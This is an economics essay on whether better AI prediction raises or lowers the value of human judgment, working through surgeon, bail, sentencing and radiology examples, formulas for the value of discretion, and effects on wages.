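In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) use "judgment" to mean only knowing the payoffs. Predictions are more useful to people who know the payoffs, so better predictions should raise the demand for judgment. The economists expect AI to narrow pay gaps where workers differ mainly in how well they predict, and to widen them where workers differ in judgment.

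### A surgeon with and without a scan

*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) gives a simple version of the model. A safe action has a known payoff $S$. A risky action yields $R$ in a good state and $r$ in a bad state, and the two states are equally likely. The average of $R$ and $r$ is below $S$, so someone without a prediction chooses the safe action.

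Suppose a surgeon can prescribe a drug, which does 60 units of good, or operate. The patient has one of two diseases. An operation does 100 units of good against the first and none against the second, or 50 on average, so she prescribes the drug. A scan that always identifies the disease would let her operate only on patients with the first one, and the average benefit would rise from 60 to 80. (The numbers are invented.)

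Judgment here means noticing what an operation would be worth to a particular patient. For one patient in five, a successful operation would also relieve an old injury, so it is worth 150. Another one in five is a pianist whose hands the operation would weaken, so it is worth only 50.

| What the surgeon can notice | Average gain without the scan | Average gain with the scan |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden benefit | 3 | 0 |
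| The hidden cost | 0 | 1 |

Without the scan, noticing the old injury raises the expected value of operating to 75, 15 more than the drug's, for a fifth of patients. With the scan, she would operate on everyone with the first disease anyway, so noticing the injury changes nothing. Noticing the pianist's hands matters only with the scan, because she wouldn't operate without it. Noticing them gains 10 units for the one patient in ten who is a pianist with the first disease.

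In this example, better prediction lowers the total value of the surgeon's judgment from 3 to 1. If the drug did 70 units of good instead of 60, the total would rise from 1 to 2. For somebody equally good at noticing benefits and costs, Agrawal and colleagues show that better prediction raises the value of judgment only if

$$S - r > 2(R - S)$$

For the claim to hold, the possible loss from the risky action has to be more than twice the possible gain. The popular version leaves out this condition, though the economists themselves stress that not all human judgment complements AI.

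In their later models, too, prediction makes judgment more valuable only under certain conditions. In the 2019 version, working out payoffs takes time, and a prediction saves the decision maker from thinking about situations that won't arise. That makes judgment more useful unless she thinks so quickly that she would have worked through every situation anyway. In the 2025 version, Agrawal and colleagues assume that people put in less effort when they have a good tool. Knowing the right treatment for each disease then becomes more valuable only if the final diagnosis is still more accurate despite the doctor's reduced effort. The recruiters who stopped checking a good algorithm show how that condition could fail.

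### What the override studies measured

Most override studies compared how well people and algorithms predict outcomes such as missed court dates, early resignations or heart attacks. The best bail studies deliberately compared judges with an algorithm at the same release rate. A judge's result on such a test depends on how well they predict who will miss court, not on how wisely they weigh the harm jail does.

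The poor record of the mid-Atlantic judges is a reason to place less value on letting judges override a prediction. It doesn't refute the claim that knowledge of payoffs becomes more valuable, because the researchers held the payoffs fixed.

The override studies are much better evidence about checking AI output, another role that many office workers are moving into. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that people largely can't do the oversight these policies require.

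The studies raise a doubt about how well people judge payoffs. In the simple model, whatever the surgeon notices is true, but Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that real human judgment may be deeply flawed. Judges became stricter for four shifts after a shocking case, probably not because they had learned that jail was less harmful than they had thought. If people's values shift with recent news, better predictions won't make their decisions consistent.

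### When an override shows what someone values

Some of the best evidence on the payoffs of overrides comes from sentencing judges in Virginia. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, estimated that the state's risk tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had always followed the tool, the increase would have been 15 points, so their discretion prevented nearly three-quarters of it. Young defendants' sentences would also have grown by 53% relative to older defendants', instead of 12%.

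We can turn such leniency into a statement about values. Suppose a judge imprisons 40-year-olds whose risk of reoffending is above 30%, but 20-year-olds only if it is above 45%. By the cutoff rule used for biopsies, she acts as if imprisoning the older person did 0.43 times as much harm as a new crime, and imprisoning the younger one 0.82 times as much. (These cutoffs are invented.)

A judge may be lenient with young defendants because she believes youth warrants leniency, or because she underestimates how often young people reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac favour the first explanation because courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. A researcher could test it by asking judges to write down their estimate of each defendant's risk, as the experiments with doctors did.

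Stevenson and Doleac also warn that earlier studies, including those on bail, may have mistaken this kind of mercy for bad prediction. That is a fair worry, but it doesn't explain the results in the mid-Atlantic city, where Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than the algorithm even among defendants of similar age.

If Virginia's legislature agreed with the judges about youth, it could write a higher cutoff for young defendants into the guidelines. Legislators would then make that value judgment once, instead of judges making it in every case. Agrawal and colleagues point out that automation becomes possible when someone knows the best action in each situation and can program it. They speculate that machines will handle the most common situations, where the best action is known, and the rarest, where nobody has worked out anything better than a default, while people use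 their judgment in the situations in between. Knowledge of payoffs could therefore be very valuable but provide few jobs.

### Calculating the value of discretion

An institution can put a price on discretion with a short formula:

$$\text{value of discretion} = \text{errors avoided} \times \text{cost per error} - \text{cost of the human's time}$$

The number of errors that human overrides prevent is the number the algorithm would have made alone minus the number that remain when people can override it. It is negative if overrides add more errors than they correct.

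Suppose nine in ten decision makers add 3 errors per 100 cases when they can override an algorithm, and one in ten removes 3. Everyone handles the same number of cases. (These figures are also invented.)

| Who may override | Change in errors per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.4 more |
| Nobody | None |
| Only the best tenth | 0.3 fewer |

If an error costs \$1,000 and reviewing a case costs \$5 in staff time, giving everyone discretion loses \$2,900 per 100 cases. Giving it only to the best people gains \$250, which is small because they handle only a tenth of the cases.

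This calculation assumes that the institution knows who is skilled. If it gives discretion to a group in which a share $q$ is skilled, the group avoids a net $3q - 3(1-q)$ errors per 100 cases, which is positive only if $q$ is more than half. Once we include the cost of time, $q$ must exceed 58%. More generally, if skilled people remove $a$ errors and the others add $b$, discretion reduces errors only if $q > b/(a+b)$. A court could accept a lower share of skilled people if each good override prevented much more harm than each bad one caused.

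When skill is rare, even a fairly good test can select mostly unskilled people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are skilled, and 80% of the skilled people and 20% of the others pass a test. Then 80 skilled people and 180 others pass. Only 31% of those who pass are skilled, so giving them all discretion would add errors. If everyone took a second, independent test of the same quality, 64 skilled people and 36 others would pass both. Giving discretion to that group would reduce errors, but by less than a third as much as giving it to only the 100 skilled people.

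Real institutions may not have a test even this good, given how hard it was to identify the skilled judges in the mid-Atlantic city. An institution might do better to find out what its best people know. If they avoid 3 errors per 100 cases because they know a fact that staff could record and add to the score, adding it would prevent 3 errors per 100 across all cases, ten times the 0.3 prevented when only those people use it.

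Human review can also have disadvantages beyond the wages it requires. In the 2018 model, a person who monitors more kinds of decisions becomes worse at spotting hidden drawbacks in each. Agrawal and colleagues show that she should leave some decisions to the machine, even though her input would improve them, so she can concentrate where her judgment matters most.

Counting errors can also miss the benefits of human discretion. Applicants who know exactly how a fixed rule works can adjust what they report to suit it. *Adversarial Elicitation* (2026) models this problem and finds that human discretion and a fixed rule can reinforce each other, because the possibility of human intervention affects what people reveal. A firm that measured its managers' overrides while applicants were still honest might underestimate what it would lose by banning overrides.

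### Who would earn more

An employer deciding what to pay a decision maker should ask how much she adds to the algorithm, which can be very different from how well she decides alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes this distinction for AI by defining its marginal value as the value of the human and the AI together minus the value of the human alone. Applied to the human, the same definition gives the value of the two together minus the value of the AI alone.

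Suppose an algorithm is right in 80 of 100 cases. One doctor is right in 78 on her own, but she relies on the same facts as the algorithm, and together they are right in 81. Another is right in only 65 on his own, but he asks patients about things that aren't in the record, and together he and the algorithm are right in 85. The second doctor is more valuable to work with because he improves the algorithm's accuracy more, even though his own predictions are less accurate. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that a decision maker who uses the right strategy is guaranteed an improvement when the human's and the AI's errors are negatively correlated, so that each tends to be right where the other is wrong.

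People with this rare skill could earn a large premium even if the average decision maker earned none for her discretion. In the invented case above, the average person's overrides add 2.4 errors per 100 cases. An employer should be willing to pay extra for someone whose overrides remove 3, but only if it can tell the two people apart.

Some data from the market for AI evaluators are consistent with this. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) uses records from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and assess AI. The pay premium for expertise averaged about 15–25%, but it was 35–50% for the quarter of workers with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials, and close to zero for routine work. However, the data come from one company that sells this labour, and scarce credentials don't prove that somebody can improve on a model. A professional position doesn't guarantee it either,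 as the mid-Atlantic judges show.

Knowing one's own limits may be part of what makes human judgment valuable. In an experiment reported in *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, AI helped people with low ability most, but among people of equal ability, it helped more when they judged their own ability accurately. The researchers estimate that AI would reduce inequality in performance nearly twice as much if everyone knew their own ability.

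Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb base their forecast about pay gaps on two studies of productivity and performance. In a call centre, an AI tool raised output by 34% among novices and hardly changed it among experienced workers, which they interpret as AI replacing human prediction. In a university debate competition, AI made the stronger debaters 12% more likely to win and did little for the weaker ones, which they interpret as a sign that AI makes judgment more valuable. The second interpretation uses "judgment" too loosely, because a debater who picks the most persuasive of several suggested arguments is predicting how the audience will react, and may know no more than her opponent about what matters.

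The effect on wages also depends on which tasks are left to people. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) argues that automating a job's easier tasks raises wages but reduces the number of people who qualify, because the remaining work requires more expertise, and that automating the expert tasks has the opposite effects. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) reports that as computers took over routine work, accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% and their employment fell by 32%, while inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% and their employment grew by 175%.

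Pay for people who override algorithms could rise or fall, depending on which tasks AI takes over. If AI handled the obviously normal mammograms and left the difficult ones to radiologists, their pay might rise while their numbers fell. If it took over the difficult predictions and left people to explain the results, more people could do the job for lower pay. The ability to find out what a patient values would keep wages high only if few people had it.

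A scarce skill can also protect a job without protecting its pay. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that pay more for a worker than for renting a machine only if the worker has some net advantage over it. In one simulation, AI improves at everything except coordination. People who are good at coordinating keep their jobs and move into teams of machines, while people whose strength is production leave employment. Wages fall for both groups.

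Employers may find it difficult to reward good judgment. If a manager could write down in advance which action is right in each situation, a machine could follow the instructions. Agrawal and colleagues therefore expect firms to rely more on subjective performance reviews as human judgment becomes more important. Those reviews would bring back much of the noise and bias that algorithms were supposed to reduce.

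### Gathering information and weighing it

The radiology experiment suggests that collecting facts may be worth more than weighing them, since radiologists did better when they had the patient's history but, on average, not when they had the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues compared diagnostic quality with the cost of radiologists' time and found it best to leave most cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone. If radiologists had correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own assessment, it would have been best to assign many more cases to radiologists working with AI.

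The same may be true in court. Warnings from pretrial officers in the mid-Atlantic city predicted misconduct, but the less skilled judges used them poorly. If a formula could use those warnings better than the judges do, the city might gain more from paying officers to investigate more cases than from paying judges to think longer.

Gathering information and weighing it aren't always separable, though. A doctor decides what to ask next partly by weighing what the patient has just told her, so a clerk with a checklist might gather much less. And gathering information won't remain a well-paid human skill if machines can do it, as the AI recruiters in the Philippines did.

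### When the algorithm reads the notes too

Private information gives a person an advantage only while the algorithm can't use it. Many of the override studies tested algorithms that used fewer than ten facts or a single image. Newer models can use both images and text, such as an officer's affidavit or a referring doctor's notes.

Suppose a score is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a judge who also reads the affidavit raises that to 84. A new model that reads the affidavit is right in 83 cases by itself and 84 with the judge. She now adds 1 correct decision instead of 4, although she is as good at her job as before.

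It could even become negative if she counted the affidavit twice, as the Danish doctors did with overlapping test results. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues suggest that designers could combine all the evidence into one prediction without showing its parts, or give doctors only information that adds to what they already have. The first option would make the AI harder to understand, and the second would need good explanations and training.

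Some private information will be hard to transfer to algorithms. Legal and practical obstacles made it difficult to train the radiology AI on patients' histories, according to Agarwal and colleagues. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) add that rare events provide too few examples to learn from, and that workers have a reason to sabotage the training of a machine meant to replace them. Giving a model more documents doesn't solve the selective labels problem either, since it can't learn what threats predict if judges detain everyone who makes one.

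Wong (2026) thinks in *The Skill Content of AI* that part of the human advantage is permanent, because AI's training data contain no first-personal experience. In Wong's model, cheaper AI raises the pay for skills that depend on such experience. The override studies support this only weakly, because some of what doctors knew beyond a score may have been ordinary information that an algorithm could have used if the record had been fuller.

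Machines may also be able to learn about payoffs from people. Each time the surgeon decides not to operate on a pianist, she creates an example that could help a machine learn when an operation would do hidden harm. Agrawal and colleagues expect prediction to replace some judgment in this way. But a machine trained on people's overrides would learn all their habits. It would learn both leniency towards young defendants and harsher treatment of Black defendants from Virginia's records, and somebody would have to decide which of these it should copy.
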